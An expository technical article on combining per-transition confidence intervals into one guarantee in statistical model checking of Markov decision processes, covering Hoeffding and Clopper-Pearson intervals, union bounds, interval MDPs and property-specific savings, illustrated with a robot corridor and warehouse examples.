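# Combining per-state confidence levels into one verification guarantee

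## From transition counts to a verified property

Probabilistic verification works out how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement, such as a robot reaching its dock or a network protocol delivering a message. Its main tool is the probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a model of the system and calculates this likelihood from the probabilities of the system's individual steps. Traditionally the user had to supply those probabilities exactly. Most users can't, so someone has to run the system, count what happens and estimate the probabilities from the counts, an approach called statistical model checking. A model can contain thousands of these estimates, any of which may be wrong, but anyone who relies on the result wants a single statement, for example that the robot reaches its dock with probability at least 0.9, at 95% confidence. The difficulty is combining the thousands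 of separate chances of error into that one confidence level.

### Models, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a set of available actions in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state-action pair. P(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. This probability is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so a tester can pool every observation of the same state-action pair, whichever run it came from.

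A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Fixing a policy removes all choice from the MDP and turns it into a Markov chain, in which every set of runs has a definite probability. The basic requirement is reachability, which concerns whether the run ever enters one of a set of goal states, with no time limit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains that richer requirements, such as the robot visiting one room before another, reduce to reachability objectives on a larger model.

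The value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal from it, under a given policy or under the best one. The best values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each state to its successors:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s,a,s′) · V(s′), with V = 1 at the goal.

Value iteration solves it by starting with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After i rounds, the number at s is the highest possible probability of reaching the goal within i steps, so the numbers rise towards the true values from below. A second calculation produces numbers that fall towards the true values from above, and the program stops when the two sets are close enough.

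The running example in this section is a robot that has to cross a corridor of ten segments. On each segment, it either gets through to the next or gets stuck for good. Engineers tested each segment 1,000 times, and the robot got through 990 times on each. Each state has only one action, so there is no policy to choose, and the value at the entrance is the product of the ten crossing probabilities. Using the estimate of 0.99 for each segment, this value is about 0.904.

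A model checker returns that figure if its inputs are the estimates rather than the true probabilities. Errors in the estimates compound along the path. If the estimate for every segment were one percentage point too high, the true figure would be 0.817.

### From counts to an interval

Suppose the tester has tried a state-action pair n times, and the system has moved to a particular next state k of those times. The natural estimate of the transition probability p is k/n. Each trial either reaches that state or doesn't, so k is distributed like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

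A confidence interval method uses k and n to compute a range meant to contain p. Its coverage is the probability, before sampling, that the range will contain p. Verification needs coverage of at least 1−δ for every value of p, where the failure budget δ is the largest chance of error the user will accept. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that the Wald interval and the plain Wilson score interval are among the textbook methods that either fall short at small sample sizes or achieve 1−δ only on average over all values of p. Average coverage isn't enough because the system has one particular, unknown p, and coverage at that value may be below 1−δ.

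Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest recipe that does qualify. The interval is k/n plus or minus

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

cut off at 0 and 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues illustrate it with a die of unknown bias. Five throws produce no one. With δ = 0.1 the half-width is about 0.55, so the probability of throwing a one lies somewhere in [0, 0.55], which is about as much as five throws deserve.

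The interval's width is much more sensitive to n than to δ. Halving the width takes four times as many samples, but cutting δ tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005, widens the interval by only about 27%, because δ is inside a logarithm. This matters a lot when many intervals must share one budget.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded random quantity, so it makes no use of the fact that k counts successes. The half-width of its interval is the same whether the coin is fair or nearly always lands heads, although the second coin's results vary far less. The Clopper-Pearson interval is built for success counts. It excludes a value of p as too high if, under that value, the observed count or a lower one would have had probability below δ/2. It excludes a value as too low if the observed count or a higher one would have had probability below δ/2. The interval consists of the values that remain.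 For the die, the chance of no ones in five throws is (1−p)⁵, which falls to 0.05 at p ≈ 0.45, so the interval shrinks to [0, 0.45]. Statisticians often call this method "exact", which is slightly misleading because its coverage is never below 1−δ but is above it for many values of p.

For a single corridor segment at δ = 0.05 the two recipes come out like this:

| Recipe | Interval for the crossing probability |
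| --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0.947 to 1 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.982 to 0.995 |

The second interval uses the same thousand tests but is about a quarter as wide. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that Clopper-Pearson does especially well when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1, as it is for reliable components. Both methods assume that the tester chose n before looking at the results.

### Two different ways to be wrong

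The corridor involves two probabilities that are easy to run together.

If the estimates are right, the robot has a probability of about 0.096 of getting stuck on a run. This probability depends on the robot and the corridor, so better wheels might reduce it but more testing can't. The failure budget δ caps a separate probability, that of the tests being so unrepresentative that the verifier's claim about the robot is false. Changing δ doesn't change how likely the robot is to get stuck.

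Philosophers and engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) argues that an ordinary MDP captures aleatoric uncertainty well enough but fails to account robustly for epistemic uncertainty. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a player who chooses one of several coins to toss and wins on heads. If she knows the biases, she picks the coin most likely to land heads, but may still lose. If she doesn't know them, she can't be sure that she has picked the right coin or what her chances are. Tossing the coins beforehand reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

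A claim verified from data therefore includes two numbers, a probability and a confidence level, and swapping them changes its meaning. "The robot crosses with probability at least 0.5, at 99.9% confidence" describes a bad robot that engineers have tested thoroughly. If the numbers are swapped, the robot crosses with probability at least 0.999, at 50% confidence. That robot may be excellent, but the evidence is too weak to accept.

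A two-sided bound on the value usually takes the form of a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, under which the reported value is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1−δ. Here ε is the error tolerance, and δ bounds the probability that the whole procedure returns a value outside it.

### Interval MDPs and the worst case

Once every transition has an interval, the verifier works with a set of MDPs, called an interval MDP. The set contains every MDP whose transition probabilities lie within the intervals and sum to 1 at each state-action pair. Its robust value is the worst value of any MDP in the set or, when there is a policy to choose, the best worst-case value that any policy can achieve.

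A common way to picture this is as a game. The policy picks actions, and an imaginary opponent, "nature" in the literature, picks the probabilities within the intervals so as to make the goal as hard to reach as possible. Robust value iteration is ordinary value iteration with the opponent's move inserted:

V(s) ← max over actions a of [ min over allowed distributions μ of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′) ].

For intervals, the inner minimum takes little computation because a sort-and-fill procedure that Suilen and colleagues set out solves it directly. In an example with invented numbers, a robot is at a junction where action a can lead to a stairwell (where the robot falls, value 0), a side room (current value 0.6) or the dock (value 1).

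| Next state | Current value | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stairwell | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Side room | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Dock | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 |

To find the worst case for action a, we first give every next state its lower bound. This uses 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.75 of the probability and leaves 0.25. We then add the remainder to the next states in order of value, lowest first, filling each to its upper bound until nothing is left. The stairwell gets 0.10, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.15. The side room has room for another 0.20, but only 0.15 is left, so it ends at 0.35. The dock stays at its lower bound. The worst case is therefore 0.15 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.71, compared with 0.78 from the estimates alone.

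Suppose another action, b, leads only to the dock or the stairwell. The tester has tried b less often, and its estimated probability of reaching the dock is 0.80, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.95. Action b scores higher than a on the estimates (0.80 against 0.78) but lower in the worst case (0.65 against 0.71). The robust step therefore selects a and assigns 0.71 to the junction, so the width of the intervals has changed the choice of action as well as the junction's value.

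Sorting from the highest value down instead gives the best case, which is 0.85 for a and 0.95 for b (using 0.6 as the upper value for the side room too). Within this family of models, the best achievable value at the junction therefore lies between 0.71 and 0.95. A full run repeats such steps over all states until the values converge.

The opponent in this game can pick a different distribution each time the robot returns to the junction, while the real junction has one fixed distribution. This extra freedom does not help the opponent in interval MDPs. Suilen and colleagues report that an opponent who must choose once and keep that choice can do just as much damage, as long as the constraints at different state-action pairs are independent of each other and both sides play without memory.

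*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) explains how to get from intervals to a guarantee. If the true MDP is in the family, any policy does at least as well on the real system as on the worst member. So if the family contains the true MDP with probability at least 1−δ, the robust value is a valid lower bound with at least that probability. For the family to contain the true MDP, all the intervals must be correct at once. The usual way to limit the chance that any of them is wrong is the union bound, which adds up their separate error probabilities. An unsampled state-action pair gets the interval from 0 to 1 for each next state, so the worst member can put all the probability on the worst next state. The bound is still correct, but it may well be 0.

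### What the tester can sample, and what the verifier knows of the graph

Kueffner and colleagues sort the literature by two independent assumptions, and results from different papers are hard to compare without them.

The first assumption is about the tester's access to the system. In the most generous setting, the tester can start a run from any state. In the corridor, for example, the tester could put the robot on segment seven and watch. In the simulation setting, every run starts from the initial state, so a run tests segment seven only if the robot survives the first six. If it survives each segment with probability 0.99, a thousand runs would still give about 941 tests of segment seven. But if only one run in ten thousand reaches some part of the system, collecting a thousand samples there takes about ten million runs. Where the tester can choose actions, choosing them well can reduce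 that number. In the batch setting, the tester has only a fixed record of past behaviour. The verifier can still compute bounds that hold with the stated confidence, but they may be far apart.

All three settings assume that the tester can see exactly which state the system is in and which actions are available in each sampled state. A single overlooked action could change the best value completely.

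The second assumption is about the graph, or which transitions are possible. In the grey-box setting, the verifier knows the possible successors of every state-action pair but not their probabilities. In the black-box setting, the successors are also unknown, and the verifier has only a lower bound p_min on the probability of every transition that exists. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) defines the grey-box setting slightly differently, with the verifier knowing only how many successors each pair has, which is equivalent once it has seen them all.

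Unless the verifier knows the graph or a lower bound like p_min, no general PAC guarantee is possible for unlimited-time reachability, the probability of ever reaching a target state. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, however small, and 0 if it has none. No finite run of tails can distinguish these two cases.

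With p_min the problem becomes manageable. An existing transition has probability at least p_min, so the chance of missing it in n samples is at most (1−p_min)ⁿ. To push that below δ takes

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−p_min)

samples. In an example from Ashok and colleagues, with p_min = 1/3 and δ = 0.1, six samples are enough. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 it takes 299, and every pair whose successors matter needs its own.

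Knowing the transition graph makes the interval for the value much narrower. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for thirty minutes per benchmark, both with the graph known (grey box) and with it unknown (black box). On a model of a consensus protocol with 272 states, the interval's width was 0.009 as a grey box and 0.171 as a black box. On a wireless network model with 2,954 states, it was 0 to the precision reported as a grey box and 0.867 as a black box, which is wide enough to exclude almost nothing. Much of the gap arises because the lower bounds on the observed successors' probabilities don't always add up to 1. A black-box method has to allow for the remaining probability going to a state with value 0 or 1, while a grey-box method can restrict it to the known successors.

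Which assumption is more realistic depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues mention chemical reactions, where bounds on the rates are typically known, so p_min is easy to obtain. For machine errors, by contrast, an engineer can list the possible faults but would struggle to give a lower bound on their probabilities.

### What can be claimed about the corridor?

The corridor is close to an ideal case. The engineers could start the robot on any segment, they fixed the number of tests in advance, and they didn't have to choose a policy. They also know the graph, since the robot either reaches the next segment or gets stuck. The remaining problem is purely statistical. They need to find the largest v for which they can claim, at 95% confidence, that the robot crosses the whole corridor with probability at least v.

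The guaranteed probability can't be 0.904, because an estimate overshoots the truth roughly half the time, so a claim set at the estimate would be false about that often. Multiplying the lower ends of the ten 95% intervals could give a figure that is too high or too low. It could be too high because each interval has its own chance of missing, and if each held with probability exactly 0.95, independently of the rest, all ten would hold together only about 60% of the time. It could be too low because it assumes that the tests overestimated the probability for every segment of the corridor by as much as the intervals allow, and ten independent sets of tests are very unlikely to have all erred that far in the same direction.

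## Dividing the failure probability over every transition

The engineers can make all ten corridor intervals hold together at 95% confidence by dividing the allowed 5% chance of a false claim equally among the segments and computing each interval at 99.5% confidence instead of 95%. The lower end of each segment's Clopper-Pearson interval drops from 0.982 to about 0.978, and multiplying the ten lower ends gives about 0.80. The engineers can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the robot crosses the corridor with probability at least 0.80.

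This is the standard method, and the main argument for it is that the verifier has to certify the model only once. Every bound calculated from that model then holds with the same confidence, whatever the property.

### Why the division works

Suppose the model has m unknown transition probabilities, and the verifier computes an interval for each that misses the truth with probability at most δ/m. Let Eᵢ be the event that interval i misses. Then

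P(E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₘ) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(Eₘ) ≤ m · (δ/m) = δ.

The first inequality is the union bound. The sum counts a data set twice if two intervals miss on it, so it can overstate the probability that at least one interval misses, but never understate it. This is true whether or not the errors are independent. All m intervals are therefore correct at once with probability at least 1−δ.

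The rest of the proof involves no statistics. If every interval contains its true transition probability, the true MDP is a member of the interval MDP, so every policy's true value lies between its worst and best values over the members. A bound on the value can be false only if at least one interval excludes its true probability, which happens with probability at most δ.

The last step works for every policy and every property on the same data. If the engineers later want to know how likely the robot is to cross without passing a charging point, they can calculate this from the same interval MDP, and the 5% failure probability still covers both claims together. Meggendorfer and colleagues call learning every transition probability Model-SMC (SMC stands for statistical model checking). They report that essentially all the model-based algorithms they survey do this first, even when the user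 asks about only one property.

Dividing δ into small shares requires fewer extra samples than the size of the shares suggests, because δ appears only inside a logarithm in Hoeffding's formula. The table shows how many more samples a state-action pair needs to keep its intervals at the same width as m grows. Its last row uses the size of the largest drone benchmark model in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

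| Intervals sharing δ = 0.05 | Share of each | Samples per pair, relative to a single interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 3.5 |
| 14.9 million | 0.0000000034 | 5.5 |

A larger model also has more pairs to sample, of course, but that would be true under any method that estimates every transition.

### The algorithm of 2019

The proof is elementary, but a practical algorithm based on it for unlimited-time reachability did not appear until 2019. Brázdil and colleagues had published an algorithm with PAC guarantees in 2014, based on a reinforcement learning method called delayed Q-learning. For each state-action pair, the algorithm stored only bounds on the value, with no record of where the action led. It updated these bounds after a fixed number of samples, which had to be large enough to guarantee that every update was correct.

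Ashok and colleagues calculated how many steps this algorithm would need before its first update. A toy example with an even chance of reaching the goal or a dead end would need more than a billion. For fifteen of their sixteen benchmark entries, the number of steps had more than 300 digits, far more than any computer could simulate.

Their own algorithm counts how often each action leads to each next state, and these counts give usable bounds almost at once. It needs only a lower estimate for each transition, so it uses the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality:

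lower estimate = k/n − √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2n) ), or 0 if that is negative,

where δ_T is the transition's share of the budget. In the black-box setting, the algorithm gives any leftover probability a value of 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper bound.

In the toy example, suppose one of the first five samples reaches the goal and four reach the dead end. With δ_T = 0.1, the lower estimate for the dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the upper bound on the value falls from 1 to 0.68. With 500 samples, the algorithm would return an interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

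That calculation gives a single transition the whole budget of 0.1. To get the real share, Ashok and colleagues use the fact that a pair can't have more than 1/p_min successors if every transition has probability at least p_min. The share is

δ_T = δ · p_min / (number of state-action pairs found so far).

The example has six pairs and p_min = 0.5, so the failure probability is divided into twelve shares of about 0.008 each. With that share, the same five samples lower the upper bound only to about 0.89. Ashok and colleagues note that only one of the six pairs has an uncertain outcome, so most of the failure probability is assigned to transitions that don't need it. They add that the division is often this conservative for realistic models too.

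The algorithm alternates between sampling and solving. In the first sampling phase, it simulates runs from the initial state, picking actions at random. It then builds a partial model from the states it has found, computes the shares and the lower estimates, and runs value iteration from above and below. If the two bounds on the initial state's value are still too far apart, it starts another sampling phase, in which it picks the actions that look best under the current bounds. Each solving phase can fail separately, so phase i is allotted a failure probability of δ/2ⁱ, which keeps the total across all phases to at most δ.

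In the thirty-minute experiments, each sampling phase had 10,000 runs. In the grey-box setting, the interval for the value was narrower than 0.1 within six minutes on 14 of the 16 benchmarks, and narrower than 0.01 by the end on 15. In the black-box setting, it became narrower than 0.1 on six benchmarks, and on five it stayed at the trivial interval from 0 to 1. On a mutual-exclusion protocol in the grey-box setting, the algorithm found the value to the reported precision after visiting only 7% of the 27,766 states.

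These results mattered because nothing comparable had run before. They are weak evidence about how well an even split works, since the experiments didn't compare it with any other way of dividing δ.

### Even division in 2026

The even split is still the default. Schnitzer and colleagues describe the standard method as giving each interval δ/|S×A×S|, where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Every combination of state, action and next state therefore gets a share, including the impossible ones. A model with 1,000 states, two actions in each and two successors per action has 4,000 transitions but two million such combinations. Dividing δ over all the combinations makes a Hoeffding interval about 23% wider than dividing it over the 4,000 real transitions would.

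Their own method starts from known relationships between transitions, such as several of them depending on the reliability of the same satellite channel. It divides δ evenly over the distinct unknown expressions in the model and computes an interval for each, then uses the relationships to rule out combinations of probabilities that can't occur. This last step is the new part, and the guarantee still comes from the union bound.

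In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) take a recorded run that ended badly and look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a better outcome. They first learn an interval MDP with Clopper-Pearson intervals, dividing the budget evenly over all transitions whose outcome is uncertain. They then derive a second interval MDP, which describes what could have happened on the recorded run under other actions, and prove that it contains the true counterfactual model with at least the confidence of the first. The standard method works especially well here because the second model uses no further budget, even though it is very different from a reachability probability.

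The same work gives an idea of how much the guarantee weakens. In a grid-world task where the exact model gave an average lower bound of 249 on the total reward, the learned model gave 183 from 10,000 recorded paths and 241 from a million. On the larger medical and aircraft tasks, the guaranteed values fell somewhat below the exact ones, which Lally and colleagues attribute to larger state spaces needing wider intervals to keep the overall confidence.

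Bahmani and colleagues also assume intervals computed from data, but they leave the construction to earlier work and don't prescribe how to divide δ. They verify requirements much richer than reachability, such as returning to a region infinitely often. For these, it matters whether an interval with a positive upper end includes 0, because nature can then remove the transition and so change the graph. They call an interval MDP "stable" if this can't happen, and they show that verifying a stable one is much closer to the ordinary MDP case.

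Small shares can make a model unstable by widening its intervals until some include 0. With 1,000 samples and a share of 0.000005, a Hoeffding interval extends about 0.08 either side of the estimate, so its lower end is 0 for any transition that the tester saw fewer than about 80 times. A Clopper-Pearson interval has a positive lower end once the tester has seen the transition at least once, however small the share.

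### Small savings

A verifier that splits δ evenly can leave out transitions that don't need their own interval. If an action has only one possible successor, the probability is 1 and needs no interval. If it has two, as each corridor segment does, one interval is enough. An interval of 0.978 to 0.997 for getting through implies an interval of 0.003 to 0.022 for getting stuck, and either both intervals are correct or neither is. Dividing δ over all twenty transitions in the corridor would lower the guaranteed crossing probability from 0.80 to 0.79.

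Meggendorfer and colleagues note that this doesn't extend directly to three successors, because if two of the probabilities are each known to within c, subtracting them from 1 gives the third only to within 2c.

The corridor claim also gives only a lower bound, so the engineers don't need the upper ends of their intervals. Assigning each segment's whole 0.5% failure probability to the lower end raises the guarantee to about 0.81.

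A verifier can also draw one region around the whole distribution at a pair, so each pair needs only one share of the failure probability. Some reinforcement learning algorithms do this by bounding the total difference between the estimated and true distributions. Meggendorfer and colleagues decided against it because it scales poorly with the number of successors. With two successors, it amounts to using Hoeffding's inequality, which they had already found inferior to Clopper-Pearson.

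Much larger gains are possible if some probabilities are known to be equal. If the engineers know that all ten segments are physically identical, they can pool the tests into a single experiment with 9,900 successes in 10,000 trials and give its interval the whole 5%. The guaranteed crossing probability rises to about 0.88, compared with an estimate of 0.904. Schnitzer and colleagues call this parameter tying and use it as a preliminary step. Most of the gain comes from the extra data behind the interval, but it is valid only if the segments really are identical.

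The last improvement replaces the sum in the union bound with a product. If the estimates at m pairs are independent and each is right with probability (1−δ)^(1/m), then all are right with probability exactly 1−δ. Meggendorfer and colleagues propose using (1−δ)^(1/m) instead of 1−δ/m as the confidence for each distribution. Their lemma states this value as the confidence for the whole set, which looks like a mistake. Each distribution still needs a union bound over its successors, because their counts come from the same trials.

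The improvement is tiny. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, each distribution's share rises from 0.0000050 to about 0.0000051, which narrows a Hoeffding interval by about 0.1%. At this δ, the share never grows by more than 2.6%, however many distributions there are.

### When the runs decide the sample sizes

Meggendorfer and colleagues justify the product rule by saying that the distributions in a Markov system are independent, and so are the events of estimating them correctly. That's right for the corridor tests, because the engineers tested each segment separately and fixed the number of tests beforehand.

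If every run has to start at the entrance, the two intervals' misses aren't independent. Segment two is then tested only as many times as the robot gets through segment one. If it never gets through, the interval for segment two runs from 0 to 1 and always contains the true probability. So the chance that the second interval misses depends on what happened on the first segment.

The product rule still holds here, but for a different reason. The results on segment one determine how many times the robot attempts segment two, and given that number, the attempts are independent trials with the same success probability. So whatever the results on segment one, the second interval holds with probability at least 1−δ₂, where δ₂ is its share of the failure probability. This includes the cases where the first interval holds, so both hold with probability at least (1−δ₁)(1−δ₂). Repeating this step extends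 the product to the remaining segments. The argument works for any model in which a run never visits the same state twice, as long as the tester fixes the policy and the number of runs in advance.

The argument fails when there are loops. If the robot can return to a junction, the outcomes there affect how often it comes back, and so affect the sample size at that junction. The same happens when the tester uses early results to choose later actions, as the 2019 algorithm does. An action with unlucky early results may look poor and get few further trials, so its estimate stays close to those results.

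This is a bigger problem than losing the product rule. A Clopper-Pearson interval has guaranteed coverage for a sample size fixed in advance. If the outcomes influence the sample size, the interval may miss more often than its share of the failure probability allows. The union bound relies on the individual guarantees, so it can't correct them. An interval that holds simultaneously at every sample size solves both problems. Whether it ever misses depends only on the sequence of outcomes at its own pair. That sequence is independent of the sequences at other pairs, so the product rule is valid again.

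Since the product rule gains so little, a verifier who has any doubt about independence loses almost nothing by using the union bound. It is far more important to check whether each interval is still valid when the data have influenced its sample size.

### When the number of states is unknown

The proof also assumed that the verifier knew m before seeing the data, but someone who explores a system by simulation often doesn't. Ashok and colleagues divide the failure probability by the number of pairs found so far, which depends on the same runs that supply the estimates.

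A constructed example shows why that needs care. From the initial state, the only action leads with probability 0.01 to a region with 10,000 state-action pairs, and otherwise it ends the run. The tester makes 300 runs, and the verifier divides δ = 0.05 equally over the pairs found. There is a 4.9% chance that no run enters the region. The model then seems to have a single pair, which receives the whole 5%, and a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound puts the probability of ending at once at 0.9901 or more, which is false because the true probability is 0.99. If some run does enter the region, the verifier divides another 5% over the pairs found. Together, the two cases allow a total error probability of nearly 10%, because the initial pair receives the largest share of δ when the runs miss the region and the data are most misleading.

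The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues would avoid this mistake because its calculation has slack. It reserves shares for 1/p_min successors at every pair, and its Hoeffding estimates are loose. However, the simple union-bound proof still doesn't cover a division that depends on the data.

One safe alternative is to fix the shares in order of discovery. The first pair that the tester finds gets δ/2, the second δ/6, the third δ/12 and the j-th δ/(j(j+1)). These shares add up to δ even if the list of pairs never ends, so the tester doesn't need to know its length in advance. The tester finds a pair when it first enters the pair's state, before sampling the pair, so the pair's outcomes can't influence its share. In the constructed example, the initial pair gets 2.5% whatever the tester finds later.

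Pairs found late get smaller shares as a result. The 10,000th gets about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is a ten-thousandth of an even share. Its Hoeffding interval is only about 31% wider, because the width depends on the share only through a logarithm. If the verifier knows even a rough upper limit on the number of pairs, giving each pair δ divided by that limit is also valid and may well be better.

Learning the graph also uses part of the allowed failure probability. In the black-box setting, a run that keeps circling among a few states may be permanently stuck there, or it may not have left yet. The verifier can lower the value of these states to 0 only after enough samples of every action that appears to stay among them. With p_min = 0.01, the formula for missed transitions gave 299 samples per state-action pair when one pair could use the whole 5%. If the 5% is split into 10,000 equal shares, each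 pair needs 1,215 samples.

Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a way to learn the successors from the intervals. Once the lower ends at a pair add up to more than 1−p_min, less than p_min of the probability is left, which is too little for another transition. (They write p_min for the threshold, but the argument needs 1−p_min.) This requires no extra share of the failure probability, because it follows from intervals that already have their shares. The number of samples needed depends heavily on the type of interval. For a pair whose samples have all gone to the same state, with p_min = 0.01 and a share of 0.000005, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound passes the threshold after the same 1,215 samples, while Hoeffding's inequality takes about 61,000.

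## Spending the budget only where the property depends on it

Certifying a whole model is wasteful when the engineers care about only one requirement. Many transition probabilities may not affect its value, and a verifier who knows the graph can often identify them before collecting data. These transitions need no share of the failure budget. They also don't need testing, which usually saves more effort than the freed budget does.

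Meggendorfer and colleagues call the problem of bounding one value Property-SMC, to distinguish it from Model-SMC. Most of their savings appear in a small example. A robot starts in room A of a warehouse and has to reach the dock, with no time limit. A door joins room A to room B, and each time the robot tries it, the robot either gets through or stays where it is. From room A it can also take a ramp with three slopes in a row, and on each slope it either gets up or slides into a pit. From room B it can take a lift, which stops at the charging room or the loading bay. The charging room has two ways out, and both lead to the dock. The loading bay has no way out, and the robot moves unpredictably among its three spots.

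Each unknown distribution has two possible outcomes, so each needs one interval. Dividing δ = 0.05 evenly among the ten intervals gives each a share of 0.005, but only two of the intervals need to be kept.

| Part of the warehouse | Unknown probabilities | Left after the savings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Door, from either side | 2 | 0 |
| Ramp | 3 | 1 |
| Lift | 1 | 1 |
| Charging room | 1 | 0 |
| Loading bay | 3 | 0 |

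### Savings from the graph alone

No path leads from the loading bay to the dock, so its three spots have value 0 whatever their transition probabilities are. The charging room has value 1 because it is certain to lead to the dock. A standard graph search finds both kinds of state, and the verifier can replace the value-0 states with a dead end and the value-1 states with the goal. If one of a state's actions is certain to lead to the goal, the state has value 1 and the verifier can ignore its other actions. This is sound because these values are the same in every model with this graph, including the true one.

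Rooms A and B, together with the two door actions, form an end component, which is a set of states and actions where the robot can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Whether the door opens on 30% of attempts or 0.3%, a robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1. Both rooms therefore have the same value, which is the value of the ramp or the lift, whichever is better. The verifier can merge the rooms into one state whose only actions are the ramp and the lift. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that changing the probabilities inside an end component does not change any value in the model, as long as no transition is added or removed. They extend this result to states from which the robot cannot avoid entering the component.

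The argument relies on the robot being free to choose and having unlimited time. If it had to reach the dock within fifty steps, the chance of the door opening would matter.

Merging the rooms can also make the worst case less pessimistic. Suppose the door stayed shut in all five tests. The interval for its probability of opening would then start at 0, and nature, the opponent in the interval MDP, could keep the door shut permanently. The robot would never reach the lift, and the guaranteed value would depend on the ramp alone. The engineers know that the door sometimes opens, so this worst case is impossible, but an interval that includes 0 still allows it.

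### Replacing several steps with one

On the ramp, it makes no difference which slope the robot slides down. The verifier can treat the whole ramp as one action with a single unknown probability of success. The value of the starting state is then the larger of the ramp's probability and the lift's.

The same idea works for a larger region, which Meggendorfer and colleagues call a fragment, provided that the robot is certain to leave it eventually. If we choose one action in every state of the fragment, each entry has a fixed probability of leading to each exit. These probabilities define one large step from the entry to an exit. The new model has one such step for every entry and every combination of internal actions.

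The best value is the same in the original and new models. Any policy for the original model picks some combination of internal actions, and the new model includes a large step for that combination. The robot can also carry out any large step in the original model by following the step's internal actions. This might require memory, because the new model allows different internal behaviour for different entry points, but memory never improves the best probability of reaching a goal.

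Replacing a fragment doesn't always help. The number of probabilities to learn can be as high as

(number of entries) × (number of combinations of internal actions) × (number of exits).

A fragment with four states, two actions in each and two successors per action has 16 transitions. If it has two entries and two exits, its replacement could have 2 × 2⁴ × 2 = 64. Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore compare the two counts and choose the smaller.

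The simplest fragment is a single state that the robot can enter in only one way, and merging a series of these removes a chain. The corridor from the earlier sections is a chain of ten segments. The engineers tested the segments separately, so they have no record of a complete crossing, but they can assemble one from the first test of every segment, another from the second test of every segment, and so on. The tests are independent, so an assembled crossing succeeds with the same probability as a real one.

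| Segments merged into each step | Typical successes in 1,000 trials of a step | Guaranteed crossing probability, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 990 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 980 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 904 | 0.89 |

All three rows use the same 10,000 segment tests and one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds. Some of the improvement comes from dividing the budget among fewer steps, which gives each a larger share, and some comes from no longer assuming that every segment is at its worst at the same time.

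The engineers have to fix the order in which they combine the tests before they see the results. If they rearranged the tests so that all the failures fell in the same ten crossings, they would have 990 successes in 1,000 and would claim a crossing probability of at least 0.98 for a robot whose true probability is about 0.90.

Fragments with loops can also take a long time to sample. Suppose the robot reaches an exit only after twenty successes in a row, each with an even chance, and starts again after every failure. One sample of the large step then takes about two million small steps on average, and the verifier keeps only the exit. A tester who can start the robot anywhere would do better to test the twenty small steps separately. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that chains and other fragments without loops never have this problem.

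### What the savings are worth

Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated the effect of each change on 26 instances of nine benchmark models. Their baseline is the standard method, which divides δ evenly over all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. For a given precision, they calculated how many samples the baseline would need in the worst case to estimate every transition, and divided this by the number needed after the change. They set δ = 0.1 and averaged over 100 precisions between 0.0001 and 0.1. The table shows the resulting factors. The first row is for the Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which has guaranteed coverage, unlike the plain version.

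| Change | Smallest saving | Average | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson interval with correction | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Clopper-Pearson interval | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One interval for two successors | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Product instead of union bound | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging end components | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
| Merging chains | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All of these, for any reachability goal | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
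| All of these, for one specific property | 1.60 | 90.6 | 1,579 |

(The average for end components comes from the individual results. The preprint's summary gives it as 1.00.) Only the Mars rover model contained end components worth merging. Among larger loops, Meggendorfer and colleagues found no strongly connected region (one where every state can reach every other) whose replacement would have reduced the number of samples.

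The last row supports looking at the property first, but its average is misleading. One instance of a Pac-Man model accounts for the 1,579, and without it the average drops to about 31. The median over the 26 instances is about 5, and eleven gained less than a factor of 3. In the smallest instance of a consensus protocol, every remaining transition mattered to the property, so knowing the property saved nothing further.

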